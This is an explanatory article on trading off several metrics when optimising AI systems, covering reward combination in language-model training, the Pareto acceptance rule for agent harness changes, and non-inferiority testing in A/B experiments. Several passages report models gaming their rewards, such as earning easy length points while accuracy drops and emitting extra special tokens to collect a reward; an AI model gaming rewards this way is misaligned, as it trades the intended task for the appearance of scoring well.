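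For such reasons, refining a criterion often takes several rounds, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), a textbook by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu. Kohavi and colleagues note that revenue was a key component of the criterion at Microsoft's search engine Bing, but was not enough on its own. Kohavi also recommended reporting many other metrics alongside the criterion, to show why it changed.

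### Training a model on several rewards

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a model to be correct, brief and well formatted at once. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) described an early attempt to use limits in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score was based on how the wording of the model's reply compared with a human reply, and another on whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they maximised either score alone, a separate evaluation score first rose and then fell.

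Moskovitz and colleagues used the turning points as targets and trained the model to reach each one while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Multipliers set the weights automatically. This gave better evaluation scores than fixed weights, and targets 10% higher or lower did worse. Finding the targets requires some access to the true evaluation, which the owner often lacks. In this study, the "true" evaluation was itself an average of automatic metrics.

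Most recent work adds the rewards together. The popular training method GRPO has the model write several answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one point, GRPO turns the rewards into −0.71 and +0.71. The result is the same if the second earns both points, so GRPO doesn't reinforce that answer any more strongly for being both correct and short. The paper's alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and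 then adds the results. The second answer then gets +0.71 for one point and +1.41 for both, before a final rescaling across all the questions in a batch.

Separate normalisation also helps when one reward varies much more than the others. *Decomposer* (2026), on training a model to turn music into programs, explains that such a reward can dominate the sum even when other rewards carry significant weight. But after normalising, the weights no longer set how many seconds a percentage point is worth, because each reward now counts relative to how much it varies within a group. If a graded length reward differs only slightly between answers, normalising makes that small difference count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

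Neither method stops a model from learning to earn the easiest reward first. Liu, Dong and colleagues gave a point for answers of up to 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, a small model had learned to earn nearly all the length points, and its accuracy had dropped. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

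What worked better was to give the length point only to correct answers. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

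The competition has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point gain over the original model is less than one problem. The reduction in long answers is much too large to be luck.

The conditional reward puts correctness before brevity. A wrong answer gets 0, a correct long one 1 and a correct short one 2, so brevity can never make up for being wrong. Because each answer is either right or wrong, many tie on correctness, and brevity often decides between them. *FrogNano* (2026) uses a graded version to train a coding agent. A successful run gets 1 if it uses at most *N* tokens, and 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) if it uses a larger number *n*. Each doubling beyond *N* therefore lowers the reward by the same amount, 0.69α. Failed runs get 0 however short they are, so the reward does not favour failing quickly.

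Adding a reward for a means to an end is riskier. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a model that earns a reward for using special tokens meant to help it reason about images. Without the penalty for overusing them, the model produced up to 18.7 of these tokens per answer to collect the reward, and accuracy on a visual test fell from 51.3% to 47.0%.

### How much accuracy a shorter answer costs

Length penalties provide unusually clear data on trade-offs, because every experiment reports both accuracy and token counts. The earlier *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any answer over a fixed length. The table compares its results with LACONIC's. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests for DLER and four for LACONIC.

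| Method and model | Accuracy, before and after | Tokens per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DLER, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7%, 56.7% | 10,499, 2,466 |
| DLER, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0%, 69.7% | 7,747, 2,405 |
| DLER, Nemotron-8B | 73.4%, 73.4% | 5,996, 2,735 |
| LACONIC, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 46.7%, 44.6% | 9,940, 2,914 |
| LACONIC, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.1%, 50.3% | 5,176, 2,462 |

Cutting more than half the tokens caused little or no loss of accuracy in these models, so they must have been far behind the frontier. Much of the waste was in answers that turned out to be wrong. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-7B originally took an average of 736 reasoning steps when it failed and 245 when it succeeded. After DLER training, it took 131 and 108.

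Some losses don't show in the averages. Nemotron's overall accuracy stayed the same, but its score on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues reversed this drop by taking only the largest changes from training, scaling them down and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME and still used 46% fewer tokens overall.

Once unnecessary text has been removed, shortening answers further reduces accuracy. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tightened DeepScaleR's budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, the number it used on the tests fell from 2,462 to 1,643 and accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.1%. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried several penalty formulas with their improved training method and found that changing the formula only moved the model along the same frontier between length and accuracy. They credit the earlier gains to better training, such as leaving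 out questions that the model always or never got right. This means an owner can't make up for a weaker optimiser by refining the penalty formula.

Using one limit for every question is also wasteful, since hard questions need more reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty that gets stronger the more often the model solves a question. Liu, Dong and colleagues similarly set a limit of 2,000 tokens on questions that the 7B model usually got right and 4,000 on the rest. Average length fell from 2,405 tokens to 2,167. Accuracy hardly changed on four of the tests, but dropped from 55.6% to 53.9% on AIME.

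All these methods fix the trade-off between metrics during training, before anyone knows what a particular customer needs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a way to postpone this choice until the model is in use. Each training task comes with an effort level, and lower levels carry a stronger penalty per token. The finished model can work at any of these levels, so a company could use a low one for questions about delivery dates and a high one for disputed refunds.

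## Requiring that each change improve one metric and worsen none

Under the Pareto acceptance rule, the optimiser may adopt a change only if it improves at least one metric and worsens none relative to the baseline. The changed version then becomes the new baseline. Unlike weights, limits and priorities, this rule does not require the owner to say in advance how much one metric matters compared with another.

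To state the rule exactly, put a minus sign in front of cost and time so that higher is better for every metric. Write *mᵢ*(*x*) for the value of metric *i* in version *x*, and *b* for the baseline. The rule accepts *x* if

- *mᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *mᵢ*(*b*) for every metric *i*, and
- *mᵢ*(*x*) > *mᵢ*(*b*) for at least one of them.

If the owner can measure everything exactly, no metric ever falls, however many changes the optimiser makes. The optimiser also can't return to an earlier version, because every accepted change raises at least one metric, and going back would lower it.

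The rule lets a company use an optimiser even when its departments can't agree on weights, because a Pareto improvement raises every weighted sum with positive weights. The finance team, the support team and the account managers valued a correct resolution at $3, $8 and $15 respectively, so they preferred different versions of the support agent. All three would welcome a version that resolves 82% of requests instead of 80% at the same cost and speed.

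The drawback is that the rule refuses every trade, including very good ones.

### Two changes that pass only together

Suppose change A halves the number of look-ups the support agent makes, and change B adds worked examples of difficult requests to its instructions. (Change B has nothing to do with the version B compared earlier.) Their effects add up:

| | Resolved correctly | Cost per request | Time per request | Result |
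|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | $0.50 | 20 s | |
| Change A | 79% | $0.25 | 10 s | Refused, quality falls |
| Change B | 84% | $0.55 | 20 s | Refused, cost rises |
| A and B together | 83% | $0.30 | 10 s | Accepted |

An optimiser that proposes one change at a time gets neither accepted, so the company stays at the baseline, even though all the departments would have accepted both together. If a second of waiting costs one cent, change A is worth making as long as a correct resolution is worth less than $35, and change B is worth making as long as one is worth more than $1.25.

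The result therefore depends on what the optimiser submits as a single change. It could try combining rejected changes, but ten of them can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Testing them all would be expensive, and with noisy measurements some would pass by chance.

The effects of separate changes don't always add up, either. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that improves recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In one offline experiment, the system added modules from published papers to a recommendation model and measured its AUC, which reflects how reliably a model ranks items that users respond to above items they don't. On one dataset, a module called SORT alone raised the AUC by 0.0063, and MVSF alone raised it by 0.0064. With both modules, the gains disappeared and the AUC was 0.0004 below the baseline, a drop too small to mean much.

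A bundle can also pass with a harmful change in it. Changes A and B together raise quality 3 percentage points above the baseline, so the optimiser could add a third change that does nothing except lower quality by 2 points, and the bundle would still pass. The owner can catch this by testing the bundle with each part removed. Removing the third change is a Pareto improvement, so the owner should leave it out. Removing A makes the agent slower and more expensive, and removing B lowers quality, so there is a reason to keep both.

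### How the baseline and the order of proposals decide the result

Suppose the company can rebuild the support agent in two ways but can't combine them. One version resolves 86% of requests at the baseline's cost and speed. The other still resolves 80%, but at $0.30 and 12 seconds per request. Each is a Pareto improvement on the baseline, but once the company adopts one, the rule forbids switching to the other. At $15 per resolution and one cent per second, the more accurate agent is worth 62 cents more per request than the other, but the rule gives the optimiser no reason to propose it first.

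A small improvement can also block a large one. Suppose the optimiser finds a correction that raises quality from 80% to 81% without adding cost or time, and the company adopts it. Change A would now return quality to 80% while halving cost and time, so the rule blocks it. The two changes would have passed if the optimiser had submitted them as one. The company can avoid this problem by comparing proposals with a fixed baseline, such as the version in use at the start of the quarter. Later changes can then give up gains made since the baseline, so quality can fall from 81% to 80% but no lower.

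The rule also favours the baseline over any version that is better on some metrics and worse on others. Version C, which resolved 90% of requests for $0.90 in 35 seconds, had the lowest total cost once the company counted conversations with human staff. The rule prevents C from replacing the baseline because C is slower and more expensive to run. If the company had launched with C, the rule would prevent the baseline from replacing it, because quality would fall. If the baseline is already on the Pareto frontier, no change can pass until a new model or a price cut moves the frontier.

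*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this problem in systems that rewrite an AI agent's harness. Systems that keep only the current version often get stuck, because early design choices limit later edits or because fixing one group of tasks makes another worse. Other systems keep an archive of earlier versions so the optimiser can go back to one and try different edits.

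### How economists dealt with losers

Economists faced the same difficulty in comparing people's welfare rather than metrics. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* states their version of the rule, which is that a change increases social welfare only if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. On this view, economists cannot judge whether a change that makes anyone worse off increases social welfare, because they cannot subtract one person's loss from another's gain.

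This requirement rules out most real policies. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its restrictions on grain imports, in 1846, food became cheaper but landlords lost income. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* describes a test that Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939, which counts a change as an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers, even if they never do. John Hicks developed the idea further.

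Amartya Sen objected that a test requiring only that the gainers could compensate the losers is either redundant or unconvincing. The change is a Pareto improvement if the gainers do pay, but if they don't, the losers are still worse off, and the fact that they could have been compensated is a weak reason to accept the change. Sen also pointed out that a society can be on the Pareto frontier while some people starve, if nobody can help them without taking something from the rich.

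Changes A and B together resemble compensation that somebody actually pays. A saves 25 cents per request but loses one resolution per hundred requests, and B spends 5 cents per request to gain four resolutions per hundred. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* describes a similar effect in contracts, where a change that couldn't be judged by the Pareto criterion becomes a clear Pareto improvement when gainers and losers voluntarily agree on terms.

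The customers who get worse answers because of A may not be the ones who get better answers because of B, so a Pareto improvement in the metrics can leave some customers worse off.

The company is also in an easier position than the economists, who doubted that anyone could compare gains and losses between people. Its owner can compare cents with percentage points, but chooses not to when adopting the rule.

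### Each extra metric makes the rule stricter

If a change is equally likely to improve or worsen each metric, and its effects on different metrics are independent, the chance that it worsens none of *k* metrics is 1/2ᵏ. The optimiser would have to try an average of 8 changes to find one that passes with three metrics, and 1,024 with ten.

In practice, a change's effects on different metrics are rarely independent. Suppose the effects are normally distributed, savings of time and money have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.5 with quality. Then only 1 change in 12 passes with these three metrics. But many changes don't affect most metrics, which makes them more likely to pass. If each metric is equally likely to improve, stay the same or get worse, independently of the others, about 1 change in 4 passes with three metrics and 1 in 58 with ten.

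Owners still have good reason to add metrics. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new way of retrieving documents may improve accuracy but lead the agent to invent more evidence, and that a new tool format may save tokens but weaken limits on what the agent may do. Metrics for speed, cost and quality would show only the benefits of these changes. An owner who adds metrics for the harms will catch more of them but also reject more useful changes.

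The usual compromise is to let some metrics get slightly worse. A **guardrail metric** need not improve but must not worsen by more than a set amount, called its **tolerance** or, in statistics, the *non-inferiority margin*. If quality is a guardrail metric with a tolerance of 1 point, change A passes by itself. But a change that lowers quality by a whole point to save a tenth of a cent also passes, because the tolerance doesn't depend on the size of the gain. Small losses can also add up over many changes.

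In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to make Pi, a coding agent's harness, cheaper to run. They fixed the metrics and tolerances before the search began, and the optimiser could not change them. A candidate had to stay within tolerance on every capability metric and improve at least one efficiency metric. The search began with 152 ideas and ended with four mechanisms, one of which lets the agent edit a file and test it in a single request.

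On 51 tasks kept out of the search, the four mechanisms together cut the cost by a third, but the average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. Liu, Ye and colleagues call this comparable performance, but it would fail the strict rule. One mechanism alone, which replaces long tool outputs with short excerpts after the model has received them twice, scored 47.2 and cost 5% less than Pi. It would pass the rule, although the researchers chose it because it had the highest score on these same tasks, so part of its lead may be luck.

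### Keeping a version without deploying it

Refusing a change during a search also prevents the optimiser from building on it. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a loose rule to decide which versions to keep working on, and applies the owner's preference only when choosing a version to deploy. Its optimiser rewrites the harness around a fixed model. The paper measures quality and token cost, but not time.

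In each round, the system runs an existing version, the parent, three times on each of three training tasks. The optimiser looks through the records for failures and waste and writes a patch. The system then runs the patched version on the same tasks, also three times each, and keeps it for further work if either of these holds:

- quality rises, and cost rises by no more than a tolerance ε_C
- cost falls, and quality falls by no more than a tolerance ε_Q

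With both tolerances at zero, this is the Pareto acceptance rule for two metrics. Qian and colleagues set the quality tolerance at 10 percentage points and put no limit on cost, because an agent that no longer gives up too early may need many more steps. Their rule would keep both change A and change B. The optimiser could then add B to A and reach 83% for $0.30 in 10 seconds, which passes the strict rule when compared with the version in use. A company can therefore use a loose rule during the search and apply the strict rule when it decides what to deploy.

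#### Support from repeated runs

The same harness can give quite different results on the same task. In repeated runs of 20 tasks, the standard deviation for each task averaged 26% of the mean for cost and 19% for quality. Qian and colleagues allow for this with the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which repeats a comparison many times with different random weights on the observed runs. For each task, the weights on the three runs add up to 1, and every possible split is equally likely. The *support* for a patch is the share of 10,000 such comparisons in which it meets the rule, and the system keeps patches with at least 70% support.

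For example, suppose the parent costs $0.50 in every run of a task, and the patched version costs $0.40, $0.40 and $0.65 in three runs with the same quality. The patched version's mean is $0.48, so it would win a comparison of means. But its reweighted cost is below $0.50 only when the $0.65 run has a weight of less than 0.4. This happens 64% of the time, which is not often enough for the system to accept the patch.

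One real patch lowered the mean cost by 7% and reduced quality by 5.6 points, a drop within the tolerance. Nearly all the saving came from one of the three tasks, where quality fell by 44 points. The support was only 55%, so the system rejected the patch. When the researchers later tested it on 20 other tasks, it was 2.8 points worse and 11% more expensive than its parent.

The weights vary between runs but not between tasks, so strong support doesn't show that the three tasks are typical. The system therefore uses a larger development set to test each patch it keeps.

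#### A useful patch that a quality-only rule would refuse

The seventh patch in one search gave the agent instructions to stop looking for tools it didn't have and to do small jobs itself instead of delegating them. The parent version had scored 100% in all nine runs. The patched version cost 17% less but scored 1.3 points lower, so it would have failed both a quality-only rule and the Pareto acceptance rule with no tolerance.

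On the development set, the patched version scored 72.9% against the parent's 72.3%, and cost $0.88 per task against $1.13. The difference in quality is small enough to be noise, but the saving is substantial. When the parent has a perfect score on a small test, a patched version can only match it or score lower, so the strict rule can easily reject a real Pareto improvement.

In another search, the ninth patch made the agent read shorter versions of emails and look up several contacts at once. Quality stayed at 100% on the training tasks and cost fell by 40%. The strict rule would have accepted this patch, but a rule that required higher quality would have rejected it because the score was already at its maximum.

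#### What the search achieved

Qian and colleagues tested the method on ClawMark, a set of office tasks from several professions, and on GAIA2, where an agent handles tasks in a simulated environment that can change while the agent works. The final tests used professions and simulated worlds that were not used in the search.

| Harness | ClawMark quality | ClawMark cost per task | GAIA2 quality | GAIA2 cost per task |
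|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.9% | $1.17 | 56.2% | $0.78 |
| Optimised for quality alone | 73.9% | $1.24 | 57.3% | $0.61 |
| Both metrics, highest-quality choice | 81.4% | $1.01 | 62.9% | $0.45 |
| Both metrics, lowest-cost choice | 79.6% | $0.92 | 62.1% | $0.47 |
| Lowest cost with a quality floor | 75.2% | $0.82 | 56.1% | $0.44 |

Searching for both low cost and high quality produced better quality than searching for quality alone, probably because the search can still compare patches by cost when their quality on the training tasks is already perfect. On GAIA2, the supposedly cheapest choice was slightly more expensive than the highest-quality one, because both had been picked on the development set.

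The version in the last row costs 44% less than the original on GAIA2, but it fails the strict rule because it scores 0.1 points lower. That drop in score is far smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

To test the loose rule, Qian and colleagues repeated the cost-cutting search on ClawMark, keeping only patches that saved money. This search kept three patches instead of eleven and ended with a worse result. One patch that the stricter rule would have rejected raised quality on the training tasks from 83.7% to 87.6% but also raised cost by 10.5%, and the optimiser later built cheaper versions on top of it. They ran only one search under each rule for this comparison, so luck may explain some of the difference. A second full search on GAIA2 gave results close to those in the table.

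A tolerance may not hold on new tasks. An older method, Meta-Harness, also had to keep quality within 10 points of the original while cutting costs. On the new GAIA2 tasks, its quality fell from 56.2% to 39.8%.

The search is also expensive. On GAIA2, the optimiser wrote 25 patches at about $9.62 each, and the tests needed up to 5,520 runs of the agent at around 50 cents each. Together, the patches and tests would cost up to about $3,000. With a saving of 33 cents per task, the owner would recover this after roughly 9,000 tasks.

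### Applying the rule to groups of tasks

An overall average can rise while the agent gets much worse at one kind of work. Suppose deliveries, refunds and account questions each make up a third of support requests, and the agent resolves 80% of each. A change moves these rates to 95%, 65% and 86%. The overall rate rises to 82%, so the change passes if cost and time stay the same. If the company treats each group's rate as a separate metric, the change fails because the refund rate fell.

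*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the rule to two sets of tasks. A model receives evidence from its failures on one set, but never sees the other, and proposes small edits to its own harness. An edit must increase the number of passes on at least one set without reducing it on the other. The rule therefore excludes an edit that gains five passes on one set and loses one on the other, even though the total rises.

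In tests of this approach with three models on three benchmarks, all nine final harnesses did better on both sets. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. GLM-5's score there rose from 44% to 85% after edits that made it read every page of a list before acting and distinguish requests for action from requests for information. The smallest gain, from 48.5% to 50.0%, was on the unseen third of a set of software-repair tasks, and amounted to one more success in 66 attempts.

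These results look somewhat better than they should, because the unseen tasks are also used to choose which edits to keep. The rule discards edits that appear to do harm on those tasks, so it isn't surprising that no final harness did worse. A stricter check would use a *held-out test*, which the optimiser has no access to and gets no feedback from while it works.

If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them. The published algorithm then makes the merged harness the next baseline without requiring it to meet the rule. Shah and Kathrotia list patches that "pass alone but fail together" among the warning signs in such systems. For example, a new filter on tool output may cut off the error message that a new check needs. Testing the merged version against the old baseline would catch this.

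The rule also counts only passed tasks. Several accepted edits add a second agent to check the first one's work, which probably uses more tokens, and an owner who cares about cost would have to add it to the rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need to meet stronger requirements than keeping the pass rate from falling.

### Vetoes, a combined score and human review

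Kuaishou's system tests its changes on live users, where so many metrics move at once that a strict rule against worsening any of them would rule out almost every change. *AgentX* describes three ways to keep the guardrails from blocking too many changes.

Each part of the business, such as live streaming or advertising, has its own guardrail metrics and thresholds. An experiment mainly has to satisfy the guardrails for its own area and a few stability metrics that apply everywhere. This limits how many metrics any one change must satisfy.

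The system also combines several business objectives into one weighted score, so a change can still pass when one guardrail metric falls, if the overall balance is good. The weights set how much of one objective can be traded for another, a choice the Pareto acceptance rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The system blocks a change that makes a metric much worse and refers one that makes it moderately worse to people, who can allow it if the gain is large enough. Some metrics are only monitored. To be kept, a change must also improve its main metric by a minimum amount and pass a significance test. Otherwise, the system can extend the experiment or discard the change.

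Over three weeks, this process turned 100 of 374 ideas into live experiments, and 10 proved worth releasing to all users. The eight released in the main video feed raised the time people spent in the app by a total of 0.56%.

A change with mixed results can also lead to a better one. One experiment ranked videos higher if people tend to share, save or replay them. Watch time rose by 0.02%, which was not statistically reliable, while the number of active devices fell by 0.02% and use among people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.03%. The system concluded that the signal also favoured low-quality bait, so it redesigned the change to reward only videos above a threshold and to vary the reward with how active the user was. Watch time then rose by 0.07%, and the guardrail metrics for user experience remained stable. The falls in the first experiment may have been noise too, but recording which metrics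 fell gave the system a specific problem to fix.

### Who decides on refused trades

The owner should decide on the trade-offs that the rule doesn't allow, because the answer depends on what the owner values. If the optimiser decided how much each metric mattered, it could justify almost any change. It can still do most of the preparation for the owner's decision. For change A, it could report that the company would save 25 cents and 10 seconds per request but lose one resolution in every hundred. It should leave out any proposal that another available version beats on every metric, so that people spend time only on choices that involve a trade-off.

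The owner doesn't have to consider every trade individually. The departments value a resolution at between $3 and $15, so a percentage point of quality is worth between 3 and 15 cents per request. Counting a second as one cent, the company could let the optimiser give up a point when this saves more than 15 cents, and forbid this when it saves less than 3 cents. A person would decide the cases in between. The optimiser could also gain a point without approval when this costs less than 3 cents. Change A saves 35 cents per point lost and change B costs about 1 cent per point gained, so neither would need approval.

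This arrangement still relies on agreement, but between departments instead of metrics. It works only if someone who sets the range knows how a failure affects customers, because customers bear much of the loss but don't take part in the decision. Some requirements, such as the identity check before an account change, should stay outside this arrangement.

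## Testing one proposed change when measurements are noisy

The Pareto acceptance rule depends on a change's true effect on each metric, but the owner sees only noisy measurements. Suppose a change makes the support agent cheaper and has no effect on its quality or speed. By chance, each of those two metrics will look slightly worse about half the time, so an owner who compares averages will reject the change about three times in four. Comparing averages also leads the owner to accept some harmful changes, so the owner needs a statistical test.

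### A small test rarely finds harm

Many companies adopt a new version unless a test shows that it is significantly worse. At the 5% level, a drop is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time.

Suppose the old version resolves 80% of requests, the new version truly resolves only 75%, and the company tries each on 100 requests. The measured difference then has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 6 points, so a measured drop must be nearly 10 points to be significant. The new version would therefore pass this test 79% of the time, despite being worse. With a million requests per version, the same test would usually reject a change that lowered quality by only 0.15 points.

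*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experimentation platforms use a version of this test for changes that aren't meant to affect users, such as software upgrades. The paper points out that the test is too lenient when data are scarce and too strict when data are plentiful. The test also doesn't indicate how large the harm might be.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and deterioration

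A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which it rejects only if the data would be unlikely under it. Write *d* for the true change in a metric, with the sign set so that higher is better, and *m* for the tolerance. Three tests are useful here:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *d* ≤ 0 | The metric improved |
| Non-inferiority | *d* ≤ −*m* | If the metric got worse, it was by less than *m* |
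| Deterioration | *d* ≥ 0 | The metric got worse |

The lenient test above is a deterioration test, in which the null hypothesis is that the change is harmless. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the change does unacceptable harm, so the change fails if there is too little data to reject that hypothesis.

An owner can read all three results from a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true change. For tests at the 5% level, this is the 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. The change is superior if the whole interval is above zero, non-inferior if it is all above −*m*, and a deterioration if it is all below zero. With a tolerance of 3 points on quality, the support agent might produce these results:

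| Requests per version | Measured change | 90% interval | Superior | Non-inferior | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 point | −10.3 to +8.3 | No | No | No |
| 3,850 | −1 point | −2.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 34,600 | −1 point | −1.5 to −0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 34,600 | +1 point | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the third row, the new version is worse, but it is also non-inferior because the loss is smaller than the tolerance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the same situation for medicines in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

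If the tolerance is zero, the non-inferiority test becomes a superiority test, which a metric passes only if the data show an improvement. A metric that the change doesn't affect would then pass only 5% of the time, however much data the owner collected. The strict form of the Pareto acceptance rule is therefore unworkable for noisy metrics, and the owner has to allow each of them some tolerance. A metric that the owner can compute exactly, such as the length of the agent's instructions, doesn't need any.

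### Spotify's decision rules

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules Spotify uses to combine such tests. In one example, a change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music. Music minutes are the *success metric*, and podcast minutes are a guardrail metric, in case people just switch from podcasts to music.

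Their simpler rule is to ship a change if and only if

- at least one success metric is significantly superior, and
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.

The fuller rule, which Spotify uses, adds two conditions:

- no metric has significantly deteriorated, including some that are neither success nor guardrail metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, and
- no check on the experiment itself has failed.

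One such check is whether requests were split between the versions as planned. Suppose the company randomly assigns half its requests to each version, but its logs show 4,100 for the baseline and 3,600 for the new version. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The new version may be crashing on hard requests before they are logged, which would make its resolution rate look better than it is.

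Spotify doesn't require success metrics to be non-inferior, because its teams would then have to choose a tolerance for each one. The Pareto acceptance rule does require this, so quality, cost and time must each be both a success metric and a guardrail metric.

#### Only the success tests need a stricter level

A false positive on one success metric is enough to meet the first condition. If three independent success metrics are each tested at the 5% level, a change that improves nothing has a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of success metrics, which keeps the chance of any false positive among them at or below 5%.

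Guardrails don't need this correction, because a change has to pass all of them. A change that lowers quality by the full tolerance will pass the quality guardrail by luck at most 5% of the time, and further guardrails can only reduce the chance that it ships.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives a different reason, which doesn't work for the Pareto acceptance rule. It argues that if a success metric has truly improved, shipping is correct even if a guardrail passed by mistake. But an owner who uses the Pareto rule doesn't want a faster agent that resolves far fewer requests. The conclusion still holds, because each guardrail's own test limits the risk of a mistaken pass to 5%.

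#### Every test needs more power

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a guardrail, it is the chance that a change with no effect on the metric passes. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a change that affects none of their metrics has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. With three guardrails, the chance is about 51%.

To give the whole decision 80% power, the owner can divide the permitted 20% risk of missing a good change equally among the tests. With *G* guardrails and one success condition, each test may miss a good change at most 20% / (*G* + 1) of the time. This works however the metrics are correlated, because the chance that at least one test fails is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

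The extra checks in the fuller rule can also block a good change through false alarms. Write α₋ for the total risk of a false alarm that the owner allows, divided equally between these checks. If β is the permitted risk of missing a good change, the simpler rule's conditions must all hold with probability (1 − β) / (1 − α₋). The permitted risk per test is then

β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(*G* + 1))

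The formula in the paper's Proposition 4.1 uses α, the significance level for shipping, but the proof shows that it should use α₋. The two versions give the same answer when both levels are 5%.

#### What the corrections achieve

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the fuller rule 100,000 times for each setting, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. They compared their corrections with no correction and with the common practice of dividing the significance level by the total number of tests. The table shows how often each approach shipped the change.

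| Simulated change | No correction | Stricter significance only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good change, independent metrics | 25.5% | 32.3% | 85.9% |
| Good change, highly correlated metrics | 61.8% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| No effect, independent metrics | 4.7% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| No effect, only the guardrails highly correlated | 11.3% | 3.6% | 4.5% |

Without correction, the 4.7% in the third row is low only because the guardrails reject about two thirds of harmless changes by chance. When the guardrails are highly correlated, they tend to pass together, and the uncorrected rule ships changes with no effect more than twice as often as intended.

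The choice of significance level matters less in Spotify's real experiments. Schultzberg reanalysed 1,296 of them, which typically had two success metrics and four guardrails, though some were rollouts with only guardrails. Under the simpler rule, 32.3% of the changes would have shipped with no correction, 23.1% with only the success tests corrected, and 22.7% with the guardrails wrongly included in the Bonferroni correction. These figures don't show how many good changes the guardrails blocked, because nobody knows which changes were good.

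### How many requests the support agent needs

The support agent has three improvement tests and three guardrail tests. With an overall significance level of 5%, each improvement test uses 5%/3, or about 1.7%, and each guardrail test uses 5%. For 80% power overall, each test may miss a good change 20%/4 = 5% of the time, so each needs 95% power. This is slightly more power than necessary, because a metric that passes its improvement test always passes its guardrail test.

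The number of requests, *n* per version, that the quality guardrail needs follows in four steps:

- Each request is either resolved or not, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The measured difference between two versions has a standard error of √(0.32/*n*).
- To pass at the 5% level, the measured change must be at least 1.645 standard errors above −*m*.
- If the true change is zero, the measured change is higher than 1.645 standard errors below zero 95% of the time.
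- Both conditions fit together if *m* is 3.29 standard errors, which gives *n* = 0.32 × (3.29/*m*)².

For a tolerance of 1 point, *n* is about 34,600 requests per version, and for 3 points it is about 3,850. If the company replays old requests through both versions at about $0.50 per run, the tests cost about $34,600 and $3,850. With 80% power per test instead of 95%, the 3-point test would need only 2,200 requests per version, but good changes would often fail at least one of the tests.

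The 3-point test can reject a harmless change or pass a harmful one. A change passes 95% of the time if it has no effect on quality, 71% if it lowers quality by 1 point, 29% if it lowers quality by 2 points, and 5% if it lowers quality by 3 points.

For other metrics, the general formula is *n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/*m*², where σ is the standard deviation across requests, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are both 1.645 here. Measuring time can take more requests than measuring quality. If nine requests in ten take 10 seconds and the tenth takes 110, the standard deviation is 30 seconds. A tolerance of 2 seconds then requires about 4,870 requests per version. The company has to use the largest sample size that any of its tests requires.

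With 4,870 requests, the improvement tests have 95% power to detect a quality gain of about 3.1 points or a time saving of 2.3 seconds. A change whose only effect is to raise quality by 1 point would pass its improvement test just 19% of the time. Adding the deterioration and traffic checks, with a total false-alarm risk of 5%, means that each test needs about 96% power, which takes about 7% more requests.

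A test whose sample size is chosen for the time metric will measure some of the other metrics more precisely than their tolerances require. It can therefore show that cost has clearly risen, even though cost is still within a generous tolerance. The company should know about such a rise, which is partly why Schultzberg and colleagues keep deterioration tests on guardrails.

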